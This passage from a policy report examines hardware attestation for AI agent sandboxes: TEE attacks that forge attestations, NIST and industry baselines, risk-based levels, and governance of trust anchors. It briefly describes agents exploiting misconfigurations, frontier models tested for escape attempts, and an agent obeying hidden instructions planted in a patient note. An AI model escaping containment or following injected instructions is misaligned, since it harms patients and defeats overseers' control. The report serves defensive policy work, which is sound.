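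On Intel machines, a factory reset creates a new identity, so endorsements of the old one no longer apply. This works if the thief was a visitor who has since lost access, but an owner who stole the old key could also steal the new one.

Revoking a stolen key also leaves old records in doubt. If nobody knows when the key was stolen, any action record or inference receipt signed with it since the machine was last known to be secure could be forged. An independent timestamp for each record would at least prevent a thief from backdating new forgeries.

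Firmware updates don't stop interposers. Intel told the TEE.fail team that microcode, the low-level processor code that Intel can update, can't change the memory encryption engine. Intel recommends the cryptographic integrity setting against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop's forgery works even with that setting on.

Updates do work against some software attacks. In April 2026, ETH Zurich disclosed one called Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestations without touching the hardware. AMD gave the flaw a CVE and issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The manufacturers' distinction therefore matters in practice, since an attack inside the threat model gets a fix.

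However, an update can't always restore trust. AMD derives a new attestation key for each firmware version from a chip's secret seed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted this seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Whoever has the seed could derive the keys for later versions and falsely claim to have installed the fix, so the hospital would have to stop accepting that chip.

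### Several trust anchors and redesigned memory

The hospital could demand signatures from two independent parties, such as the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company, so that the vendor would have to defeat both. Under MITRE's Provider-Independent default for end users, however, the hospital would disregard the cloud company's signature, which may be its only evidence of where the machine is. A standard should let such a signature add to the manufacturer's evidence without replacing it.

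Adding a second brand of processor helps much less. If the same operator owns an Intel machine and an AMD machine, it can attack both. Different operators could run the same job and compare the results, and one honest operator would be enough to expose a false result. But agents often give different answers to the same request, which makes the results hard to compare. The Ritual engineer also points out that secrecy weakens as more operators hold the data. This approach therefore seems poorly suited to patient records.

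The lasting remedy is memory encryption whose output changes with every write and that detects old data. Chuang and colleagues think doing this for a terabyte of memory needs more research, and Sakurai doesn't consider it realistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but TEE.fail got around that by reading the memory bus directly. The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to build open hardware that resists physical attack. Its signing keys would depend on tiny variations in the silicon, and probing would tend to destroy the keys. The research programme for the signing component alone is due to take four years.

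## Whether attestation should become a required baseline

A security baseline is the minimum set of security properties that every system of a given class must have. A baseline for agents could require that every agent run in a sandbox, that its operator produce evidence of the sandbox, or that hardware sign the evidence. Official guidance in the United States includes the sandbox requirement and, for the riskiest tests, part of the evidence requirement. No government appears to require hardware-signed evidence for agent sandboxes.

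### NIST's guidance on agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for US federal agencies, and many private companies follow it. In February 2026 it launched a programme for AI agents that supports industry-led standards with voluntary guidelines, encourages open protocols and conducts research into how agents prove their identity (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST's description of the programme mentions neither sandboxes nor attestation.

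The centre that launched the programme has since changed its name. Its remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers testing, guidelines and help with voluntary standards, but no power to impose rules. The new name follows an executive order of September 2026 that told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so recent NIST titles use "super intelligence" even for ordinary agents.

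A related project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, comes closer to attestation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the plans in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a consultation paper that imposes no requirements. They ask whether organisations should tie an agent's identity to specific hardware, and how anyone would enforce this. They also list SPIFFE and SPIRE among the standards the project might use, but SPIRE's own checks don't rely on hardware evidence.

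The project starts with agents inside one enterprise, where the organisation can see and control them. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Starting this way is a sensible way to get results quickly, but it postpones the case where attestation would be most useful. An enterprise that can inspect its own sandboxes directly has less need of attestation than a hospital that can't easily inspect its vendor's.

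NIST staff have since published two posts on the project. The first, *Back to the Future*, suggests that people who run agents on their own computers might use a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. It also notes that many people expect cloud systems to benefit from hardware-based security, but it doesn't recommend hardware attestation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports on the second post, from 27 October. The ten principles include minimal, revocable access and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. Organisations are to apply them according to risk. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and plans a practice guide with worked examples.

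Attestation could also fit within SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts these controls to one type of system. Many organisations already have staff and procedures for assessing the controls, so they could adopt an overlay for agents quickly. But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems only as proposed use cases. The only draft available is an annotated outline for predictive AI. Even finished overlays would be optional in practice for many organisations, since NIST says they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

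### Voluntary practices for testing capable agents

The most specific official guidance on sandboxes came out on 16 October, when NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the main technical advice. Operators should allow connections only to listed addresses, route them through a monitored gateway and use each environment once where possible. They should attack their own controls before relying on them, and have outside auditors assess the controls. After an incident, they should check that the monitors, network rules and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents.

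The agencies therefore recommend both isolating agents and testing that isolation. In trade press accounts, the evidence of isolation comes from tests and auditors, not from statements signed by hardware. That emphasis fits the incidents of 2026, in which the running software would often have matched the approved hash. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the agencies expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

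The practices would help a hospital less. They define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take, and they count an attacker's hidden instructions as instructions. If the discharge-summary agent obeyed a hidden instruction in a patient's note, that would not count as a control incident. An executive at the security company Mitiga makes this criticism in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and advises potential victims to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence.

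### Proposals from industry

The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project that promotes TEEs, calls most clearly for hardware attestation. *Securing the Agentic Future* summarises the Consortium's replies to a NIST request for information and a UK government call for information on secure AI infrastructure. The Consortium asked the UK to standardise attestation reports across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA. The UK government was seeking views, and the proposal is not UK policy.

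The Consortium also asked the US to define assurance levels for "Confidential AI", which would let AI companies show that they have no technical means of accessing users' data. The hospital could use these levels to check who can read its patients' notes, but not which websites the agent can send those notes to, which is a matter of containment.

The security vendors Docker, Snyk and Keycard have proposed a broader list. Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026) introduces their Agent Baseline, a draft with 35 controls grouped under six outcomes. One outcome, "Constrain", calls for an isolated environment that blocks unapproved network destinations by default. Another calls for current evidence of what the agent is running, so that a security team doesn't have to rely on a configuration approved months earlier. This evidence is for the organisation that runs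 the agent, and Docker's announcement doesn't mention hardware attestation or proof for outsiders. The comment period on the draft closed on 30 September.

| Document | Status | Isolation | Evidence of isolation | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent initiative | Voluntary programme | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Booth and colleagues | Consultation | Not a focus | Asks about tamper-proof logs of actions | Asks about tying identity to hardware |
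| NIST's overlays for agents | Proposed, no draft | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Practices of 16 October | Voluntary | Recommended | Tests and outside auditors | Not part of the reported advice |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Industry proposal | Protects the agent from its host | Requested | Requested |
| Agent Baseline | Industry draft | Included | Included, for the agent's operator | Absent from Docker's announcement |

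### Where the law might use attestation

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs and have appropriate robustness and cybersecurity. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must test them adversarially and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A company could offer attestations as part of its evidence that it meets these duties, but the Act doesn't require them. The duties for high-risk systems have been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest. Whether they would cover the hospital's agent depends partly on whether it counts as a medical device.

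A European technical standard could give attestation a larger role. Under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. If such a standard included sandbox attestation, many companies would probably adopt it as the easiest route to compliance, though they could still choose another. The Act also uses the term "regulatory sandboxes" for supervised programmes for trying out AI systems, which are different from the sandboxes discussed here.

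The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. It provides for internal controls and an external auditor, who could use attestations to check whether a sandbox stays the same between visits. Under state laws such as Illinois SB 315 and California's audit laws, the usefulness of attestation depends on what the auditor has to check. Attestation could be useful evidence of the technical limits on agents, but if the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own published plan, it matters only if the plan promises a particular sandbox.

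Spina and colleagues propose a more direct link between attestation and compliance. The software that appraises a machine could sign a statement that the evidence satisfies one named control, such as one in SP 800-53 or the security rule of HIPAA, the US health information law. The statement would list the supporting evidence and the time. A hospital's auditors could then check some controls almost continuously instead of once a year. But Spina and colleagues call this a methodology, not a certification, and it leaves out staff training, incident planning and other duties that a machine can't verify.

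### What a common minimum would make easier

Buyers struggle to compare products that claim to control agents. In *The Agent Baseline*, written for Snyk, Huszcza (2026) gives the example of two products both sold as "agent governance". One inspects and blocks network calls, and the other issues short-lived credentials. Each does what its vendor claims, but a company that bought both might never test how its agent behaves under attack. A common list of controls would make the missing test obvious.

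A company comparing two products that it will run itself seems to need only a shared vocabulary, not a legal requirement or signatures. When the vendor runs the sandbox, a shared vocabulary makes the vendor's claims easier to read, but a customer such as a hospital would still have no way to check them.

A second reason to require a baseline is that it would simplify procurement. A single hospital may have too little bargaining power to make a vendor produce evidence just for it, and a vendor with fifty hospital customers wouldn't want to produce evidence in fifty forms. The Agent Baseline gives each control a permanent identifier, partly so that vendors can cite it when they answer requests for proposals. The risk is that vendors never provide more than the minimum. Buyers can reduce this risk by asking for more where the data is sensitive, but small buyers would again have to negotiate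 alone.

The case for a required baseline seems strongest when agents from different companies interact for the first time. A commenter from Hushmesh, a company that works on this problem, argued under NIST's post that an agent inherits its operator's weaknesses, including those in its staff, keys and infrastructure. These weaknesses add up when agents work together across companies. Agents that interact for a single transaction also have no time to negotiate what counts as good evidence, so somebody has to settle that beforehand.

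The best argument against requiring attestation is that a service can limit the damage from a badly contained agent without knowing anything about its sandbox. It can release one record at a time, issue short-lived credentials and refuse unusual requests. Services should take these precautions anyway, but they don't protect a record after the agent has received it. A service that cares where its data goes next needs evidence about the agent's environment.

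### Reasons to hold back

The most convincing objection is that the specifications are immature, so a law that named one of today's attestation formats could lock in its mistakes. MITRE's framework is still a draft, TRACE is a developer preview, and the IETF's draft format for results has an empty security section. The identity systems that attestation would have to work with aren't ready either. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on identity standards, told NIST that people and agents expect detailed results from an identity layer that "is still maturing".

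Supporters could answer that a requirement can specify the outcome and leave the format open. For example, a hospital could demand proof that an agent has no unapproved network route, and accept any method that an independent tester has verified. Waiting would also give vendors more time to build formats that other vendors' verifiers can't read, as they are already doing. This argument works for contracts and pilot projects, where the two sides can correct a bad choice. It is weaker for a law, since different regulators might accept very different evidence for the same outcome.

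The hardware cost looks manageable, since the guardrail prototype's protected machine cost about $130 a month more than an ordinary one. Staff time could cost far more, because somebody has to publish new reference values for each update, investigate every mismatch and keep the verifier running. The Confidential Computing Consortium itself lists patching agents that keep long-term state in TEEs as a challenge, and notes that confidential computing constrains monitoring. Large vendors can spread these costs over many customers, so a universal requirement would favour them over small ones.

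A required list can also lead companies to do the wrong work first. Huszcza warns that a company might spend months on a register of its agents while its main risk is elsewhere. He thinks sandboxing does "almost nothing" for an internal assistant that many employees share. The danger is that the assistant uses one person's access rights to answer another person's request, which could happen even if the sandbox worked perfectly and its attestation passed. If several doctors shared the hospital's agent, the records service would have to check each doctor's rights as well.

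This objection is more credible because Huszcza's company helped write the list. He admits that the Agent Baseline doesn't yet define what a beginner or an advanced organisation should achieve, and that a test that treats a start-up and a global bank alike "isn't much use to either". The obvious remedy is to vary the requirement with the risk.

False assurance is harder to fix. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues that governance assurances can't replace cryptographic guarantees, but even a perfect guarantee about which sandbox ran can't replace a judgement that the sandbox is good enough. A buyer who sees a certificate on a vendor's website might not ask whether it is. The guardrail prototype's developers warned against advertising their proof as a proof of safety for much the same reason.

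Banning companies from citing attestation in their marketing would be impractical and would discourage them from using it. A requirement could instead make vendors publish what the attestation leaves out, along with recent results from independent attempts to break the sandbox. The hospital might still misread these disclosures, but it would have the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

### A single minimum or several levels

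MITRE's draft already contains a simple set of levels. They are guidance for people implementing the framework, not binding requirements.

| Profile | Layers checked | What it shows | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Platform | The workload runs in a genuine TEE | The minimum for confidential computing |
| Workload | Platform and image | Which software the TEE contains | Systems that must meet compliance rules |
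| Full | Platform, image and runtime | The state of the system as it runs | High-security AI and other systems that need continuous checks |

An operator states its profile and its stance on trusting the cloud company. For example, Spina and colleagues describe a regulated system that declares "Full Depth, Provider-Independent". This is more informative than a single grade because it separates how much the evidence covers from whom a relying party has to trust.

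The profiles still don't measure containment. A sandbox that can reach the entire internet could declare Full depth if its operator had approved those connections. A sandbox with neither a network device nor a TEE wouldn't qualify even for the Hardware profile, though it might contain an agent much better. Levels for agents would therefore need to set both a minimum strength for each limit and a minimum standard of evidence that the limit is in place.

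To see how a single minimum would compare, suppose a regulator required Workload depth for every agent.

| | Coding assistant on a laptop | Hospital agent | Frontier model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the evidence | The developer's employer | The hospital | The model's developer and outside auditors |
| Workload depth for all | Most laptops would fail | Could pass with no check on live connections | Could pass with no check on live connections |
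| A level set by risk | Isolation and centrally managed limits | Full depth, plus claims about network rules and credentials | Full depth, live tests and physical oversight |

The single minimum would be too demanding for the first agent and too weak for the other two. A regulator could lower it to "run the agent in a sandbox and state the limits", which all three could meet. That would be a reasonable minimum, close to what official guidance already recommends, but the hospital would still have to trust what its vendor says.

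### The local coding assistant

Ordinary laptops generally lack the server hardware that can attest a whole virtual machine, and the main person at risk is often the one who chose the settings. Huszcza describes how the protection fails in practice. The assistant keeps asking for permission, and the annoyed developer allows more and may eventually turn the sandbox off. The Agent Baseline addresses this with controls CON-03, which calls for isolated execution, and CON-04, which calls for limits that suit the type of work and that the agent can't edit.

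An employer could enforce both controls with the tools it already uses to manage laptops. Hardware attestation would add cost, and the employer would learn little more unless it suspected its developers of faking their settings. Customers who receive the resulting software need evidence about the code, so testing before release matters more to them than the sandbox.

The answer changes if the developer gives the assistant credentials for a live customer database. The product and laptop are the same, but another organisation's data is now at risk. A level should therefore depend on what an agent can reach rather than on how its vendor describes it. The simplest way to comply might then be to move the assistant to an attested machine in the cloud and leave only its interface on the laptop.

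### The hospital agent

Attestation suits this case well because the hospital and its vendor are separate companies, the data is sensitive, and the agent's tasks are narrow enough to describe in advance. MITRE recommends the Workload profile for systems that must meet compliance rules, but it wouldn't be enough here because it leaves out the runtime layer, where the draft checks outgoing connections and changes to the kernel.

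Full depth would cover both, provided the hospital supplied or approved the network rules. The hospital would also need to ask for the claims about credentials and the gateway, since MITRE's profiles don't require them. A Provider-Limited stance seems best for trust in the cloud company, because the hospital could then accept the company's signature alongside the processor manufacturer's.

No adopted standard covers all this today, so a legal duty would be premature. The hospital could instead require attestation by contract in stages, starting with an independent test of the sandbox and a hash of the tested version, and adding runtime evidence when suitable products exist. Until then, it could limit the agent to a few records at a time, which would also limit the harm a false or outdated attestation could cause.

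### The frontier model under dangerous-capability testing

Here the testers expect the agent to look for a way out, so both the limits and the evidence should meet the highest level. The practices of 16 October are a good starting point for the limits. Before each run, somebody outside the team that built the environment should try to reach the outside world from every machine in it. The agencies also suggest planting canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its intended bounds. They can reveal an unknown route that no list of approved software would show.

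The benefit of attestation depends on who is checking. A developer that sends its model to an outside testing company could refuse to run the model until the company's environment passes a check at Full depth.

An outside auditor checking the developer has a harder job because the developer owns the hardware. For these audits, a baseline should require attestation only if it also requires supervised access to the machines, and the auditor should reassess the sandbox for each more capable model.

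## Who would control the standard and the trust behind it

If hospitals or regulators demand attestation, the people who run the standard will help decide which companies can sell agents. A vendor with a good sandbox could lose a customer because the format has no claim for its type of isolation, or because nobody has approved its latest update. The web and the mobile phone industry have already had such disputes, which are better evidence of what can go wrong than the short history of agent standards.

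### Six powers

A standard for sandbox attestation would create at least six powers.

| Power | Who could hold it | Abuse or failure | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining claims | A standards body, or its largest contributor | Definitions that only the contributor's product meets | A published charter, open meetings and a limit on each company's votes |
| Publishing reference values | The vendor, or an independent tester | The vendor approves its own weak sandbox, or the tester delays a rival's update | Public source code that anyone can rebuild and hash |
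| Operating verifiers | A cloud company, a chip maker, a specialist firm or the hospital | False passes, or an outage that locks out every agent | Another verifier that can appraise the same evidence |
| Accrediting verifiers | A government body, an industry group or auditors | Easy approval for members that pay fees | Public tests that include evidence that ought to fail |
| Revoking trust | Chip makers for chips, verifiers for software, relying parties for verifiers | A stolen key stays valid, or a competitor loses access without good reason | Published reasons, notice and a right of appeal, except during an attack |
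| Reading the records | The customer, auditors or the operator of a log | Somebody learns a vendor's secrets or a patient's condition | Limits on access, and hashes in place of contents |

Few of these checks exist yet for agent sandboxes, and no organisation appears to accredit verifiers for them. The risk grows when one company holds several powers. If a competitor of the appointments vendor published the reference values and ran the verifier, it could leave the vendor's new version off the approved list for a month, and the hospital would see only a failed check.

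Default settings are a less obvious source of power. The AgenTrust project publishes both the TRACE specification and its reference software, cMCP. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), an attestation stays valid for 24 hours by default, during which an agent making five calls a second could make 432,000 calls. MITRE's draft calls for runtime evidence every 60 seconds. Customers can change cMCP's setting, but many will probably keep the default.

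### TRACE's move to the Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026) promised vendor-neutral governance for TRACE when OPAQUE and its four partners handed the project over in August 2026. In the same announcement, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, who leads TRACE, welcomed an arrangement in which "no single company gets to define what counts as proof".

TRACE does not appear to have a public charter that sets out its decision rules, so it is unclear how many votes OPAQUE has, who can approve a new version, or how an outsider could appeal. cMCP has its own governance document, but rules for one piece of software wouldn't settle who controls the format.

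The plans for TRACE's home have also changed. In June, AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) named the Agentic AI Foundation as the intended home. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE announced that the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later learned that both had removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements. Neither seems to have explained why. The removal leaves open which committee will decide technical questions. It doesn't prove a dispute, since OPAQUE's original release also described standards discussions across CoSAI as ongoing.

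By October, cMCP's documentation labelled its records as version 0.2 of TRACE, a version that AgenTrust had listed in June as planned. The web domain in the format's formal name had also changed, so a verifier that looks for the exact old name would reject the new records. Such changes are normal in a developer preview, but a company that builds on TRACE still needs to know who can make them.

Agent Name Service, another Linux Foundation project, shows that publishing the rules is feasible. It links an agent's name to a web domain that the agent's operator controls. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports that the project's steering committee starts with five seats, three held by people from GoDaddy. The project must hold an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats. Until then, GoDaddy could win any simple majority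 vote, but outsiders can see this and know the deadline for changing it. TRACE should publish at least this much about its own governance.

The Linux Foundation also cites nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's reference library in ten weeks as evidence of adoption. This figure doesn't measure deployment, because PyPI, the public index of Python software, counts a download each time a computer fetches a package, and automated test systems may do this many times a day. About twenty teams, each fetching the library 100 times a day, would account for the whole figure.

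Even a real installation of cMCP may attest nothing, because it can run on an ordinary laptop in a software mode that signs its records without any hardware evidence. It also has an advisory mode that logs forbidden tool calls but lets them proceed. A better measure would be the number of services that reject an agent when its hardware evidence fails, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Browser makers and certificate authorities

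Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, proposes an open format in which anyone can produce evidence with free tools and companies charge to vouch for it. He compares these companies to certificate authorities (CAs), which confirm to web browsers that a key belongs to a particular website.

The comparison leaves out browser makers, which hold certificate authorities (CAs) to their rules. CAs and browser makers vote on minimum rules, called the Baseline Requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum can't remove a CA that breaks them, but browser makers can, because each one chooses which CAs its browser trusts.

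In 2019, the Forum voted on whether to cut the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted supported the proposal, but most CAs voted against it and it failed. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. Other large browser makers followed, and the CAs had to comply.

Browser makers have also put CAs out of business. In 2011, attackers used the Dutch company DigiNotar to issue false certificates, including one for Google. The main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Symantec was a much larger CA, so Google and Mozilla withdrew trust in stages during 2017 and 2018 to give websites time to switch.

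This system has worked fairly well, but it gives a few companies a lot of power. Google, for example, makes the most popular browser and runs a certificate authority (CA). Public discussion of CA removals limits abuse but doesn't end the conflict of interest.

Agents have no equivalent of the browser makers. If one hospital rejects a careless verifier, the verifier loses one customer. A national health service or a company that sells records software to hundreds of hospitals might have enough buying power to enforce a baseline.

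Mistakes would also be harder to find than with website certificates. Public logs list new certificates, so a website's owner can search for ones they never requested, but a hospital has no similar way to find forged attestations. Replacing the issuer would be harder too. A website can get a certificate from another certificate authority within minutes, while a vendor whose chip maker lost the hospital's trust would have to move to different machines.

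Siddique acknowledges that a commercial authority would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid. He also warns that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer. He leaves the remedy to wider review and suggests that any commercial layer should be optional and replaceable. It would be safer to agree on who can remove an authority before any has thousands of customers, because removing one will become more disruptive as more customers depend on it.

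### Google's proposal to attest browsers

In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a system that would let a website ask a visitor's browser for a signed verdict on the visitor's device and software. An outside party, such as the maker of the operating system, would issue the verdict, and the website would decide how to treat the visitor. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots and fraud without tracking people.

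Mozilla and several smaller browser makers objected. Critics feared that websites would turn away new or modified browsers and unusual operating systems. The engineers had considered a safeguard in which browsers would withhold the verdict on a small share of visits, to discourage websites from rejecting everyone without one. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower tool for media inside Android apps.

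Google never deployed the system widely, so nobody knows how many people it would have excluded. But the case shows that public criticism can stop an attestation scheme before websites depend on it.

The safeguard wouldn't suit the hospital, which can't admit a few agents at random without evidence. The hospital also has a stronger reason than a website to ask for attestation, because the vendor wants other people's medical records, while a person reading a website on their own computer usually threatens nobody. The local coding assistant is more like the person reading a website. If websites that host code demanded attestation from every assistant, a volunteer might need an approved operating system to contribute to an open-source project.

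### Independent versions of Android

Many apps already use Google's Play Integrity to check whether they are running on a genuine device with a version of Android that Google has certified. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android with extra security features, fails the stronger checks because Google hasn't certified it, so some banking apps won't run on it.

GrapheneOS's developers complain that old phones without recent security updates can pass Google's check while their system fails it. In 2025, Google began requiring a recent security update for the strictest verdict on newer versions of Android, but apps can still accept a weaker verdict.

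Android has a form of hardware attestation, separate from Google's verdict, that identifies the key used to sign the operating system. GrapheneOS publishes its keys, so an app's developers could add them to the list they accept. But this takes extra work for a small number of users, so many developers rely only on Google's verdict.

The same thing could happen with sandboxes. A popular verifier might accept the best-known products and reject everything else, and most hospitals would never change the verifier's list. The sandbox tool nono met the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy's threshold against data theft, while the cloud service E2B did not. A verifier that listed only E2B's hashes would accept E2B and reject nono, despite nono's stronger protection against data theft.

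However, Google's certification comes with commercial terms for its apps, which a neutral sandbox standard could avoid. The hospital's vendor also has engineers and a contract, so it can argue for approval in a way that a phone's owner can't. A volunteer who maintains an open-source sandbox has little more bargaining power than the phone's owner.

### Dependence on a few chip makers

Most hardware evidence available today depends on AMD, Intel or NVIDIA. cMCP relies on AMD's and Intel's online services to check evidence from their processors, and AgenTrust plans to use NVIDIA's service for GPUs. A chip maker could stop certifying new machines for a customer, or an outage could leave verifiers without the certificates they need. AMD and Intel also helped write TRACE, and they would gain if customers had to buy processors with a TEE.

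Even simple labels can favour certain products. AgenTrust rates evidence from AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX as "High" assurance and evidence from a TPM as "Medium". That ranking is reasonable if the threat is the host, because a TPM doesn't encrypt a virtual machine's memory. But the ranking, like MITRE's profiles, doesn't measure containment.

The hospital would still depend on chip makers if it refused attestation, because its data already passes through their processors, and a malicious processor could leak the data whether or not it signed anything. Attestation mainly adds the power to exclude new manufacturers, which can't produce acceptable evidence until verifiers recognise their root keys. A standard could limit this power by publishing the tests a new chip has to pass and by describing sandbox limits without reference to one company's hardware. Verifiers can store copies of certificates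 to get through short outages.

### Access for small and open-source developers

The TRACE format is easy to try. The specification is free, cMCP has a permissive open-source licence, and AgenTrust offers a guided test that takes about ten minutes on a laptop. But knowing how to produce a record doesn't put a developer on a hospital's approved list.

Approval could be the larger burden. A project that releases an update every week would need 52 new sets of reference values a year, and double that if it supported both AMD and Intel. A large company can employ someone to handle this, but a volunteer might release fewer security fixes, which would make the sandbox less safe.

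The web had a similar problem with the cost of certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has issued them free and automatically since 2015, and it is now one of the largest certificate authorities. A non-profit verifier could do something similar for sandboxes by rebuilding each release from public source code, running the standard tests and publishing the hashes.

Automation would work less well for sandbox attestation than for Let's Encrypt, which only has to confirm that an applicant controls a web domain. Automatic tests can check that a forbidden connection fails, but they can't show that a gateway has no unknown flaws. A new type of sandbox would still need a human assessment, which somebody would have to pay for. Large relying parties have a good reason to contribute, since they would otherwise have fewer products to choose from.

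### National control of trust anchors

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are American companies, so a foreign government may worry that US sanctions or secret orders could affect its hospitals. The worry about sanctions is realistic, because they have already affected website certificates. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several foreign certificate authorities (CAs) stopped serving Russian organisations because of sanctions. Russia set up its own CA, but the main Western browsers don't trust it.

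National control also has dangers. In 2019, Kazakhstan told people to install a government certificate that would have let it read their encrypted web traffic. Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate in their browsers. A government that controlled the verifier for agent sandboxes could similarly have it approve a sandbox that copies data to the police, and the foreign companies that might object would be less able to see this.

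*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) argues that the EU, the US and China are developing fundamentally incompatible rules for AI, and that some of the conflicts cannot be reconciled. For example, one country might require a vendor to keep detailed records of its agents while another forbids sending those records abroad.

Countries with conflicting laws could still share one format. Each hospital could choose a verifier under its own country's law, and a multinational vendor could send the same evidence to several verifiers. A local verifier would still depend on the chip maker's root key. It could use stored certificates to keep checking known machines after a foreign order, but it would need reliable reports of stolen keys and the chip maker's cooperation to check new chips.

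OPAQUE calls the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) the "sovereign AI anchor" of TRACE. TII is a research body of the Abu Dhabi government and helped to write the format. OPAQUE doesn't explain in its announcement whether the title carries any authority. A charter should define TII's authority, because a government institute with a veto would have much more control over the standard than one that only contributes code.

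### Trade secrets and patients' data

Evidence detailed enough to be useful can reveal information the vendor or a patient wants to keep private. A full list of network rules may name the vendor's suppliers. A processor's permanent identifier lets anyone who collects attestations count the vendor's machines and link its customers.

cMCP limits the details of each tool call in its records to the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. This is much better than copying the whole request, but a tool's name can still give a lot away. If a record shows that an agent called `read_hiv_result` at 14:05, someone who knows which patient had an appointment then could guess the rest.

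Public logs increase this risk. AgenTrust already has a public registry for TRACE records, and Siddique describes work on anchoring every cMCP record in a transparency log. Publishing a hash instead of the record seems safe, but a hash of predictable content is easy to guess. If a record contained only a tool's name and a six-digit patient number, an attacker could hash all million possibilities in about a second and look for a match. Adding a long random value prevents this:

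published value = hash(random secret, record)

The hospital keeps the secret and the record, and gives both to an auditor who needs to check the entry. If a patient later has the right to have the data erased, the hospital can delete both, and the published value is then useless to anyone else. The time and number of entries would still be visible, so a busy night on a small ward might stand out. Publishing one combined hash for each day would hide this, but it would give less exact evidence of when something happened.

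A private review by an independent assessor would work for trade secrets, as it would for TRACE's hashed policies. Such a review relies on the assessor's honesty, which is another reason for accrediting assessors.

### Liability when an attested sandbox fails

Suppose patient records leak from a sandbox that passed every check. The attestation would only weakly support a claim by the vendor that it did its job, because TRACE evidence doesn't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or legally compliant (Mboizi, 2026, *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*). A sensible contract would assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented the failure.

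| Cause of the leak | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The vendor widened the network rules between two checks | The vendor |
| The verifier accepted old evidence | The verifier's operator |
| The gateway had a flaw that a competent test would have found | The vendor and the assessor |
| Somebody used an interposer to steal the processor's signing key | Whoever controlled access to the server |
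| The agent sent the model provider more data than it needed | The vendor, and the hospital if it approved rules that were too broad |

The hospital may struggle to recover money from some of these parties. Open-source licences such as cMCP's normally disclaim all warranties. Intel and AMD publicly exclude interposers from their threat models, so a claim against them would be difficult. A commercial verifier could accept liability for its own mistakes, which is one advantage of Siddique's model. But DigiNotar's bankruptcy shows that a failed authority may have no money left, so accreditation should require insurance.

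A law could also go wrong by treating a valid attestation as a complete defence. Vendors would then have little reason to fix weaknesses the check doesn't cover, and patients would bear the resulting harm. If an attestation counted only as evidence of reasonable care, a patient's lawyers could still ask whether the vendor had ignored a failed test or a safer design.

Some vendors may avoid attestation because its records could be used against them in court. A hospital's contract can address this by requiring the vendor to keep the records and stating that any missing ones count against the vendor. The records may need to stay credible for years because a patient might discover a leak long after it happened. TII's contribution to TRACE includes signatures designed to resist future quantum computers, which could otherwise be used to forge old records.
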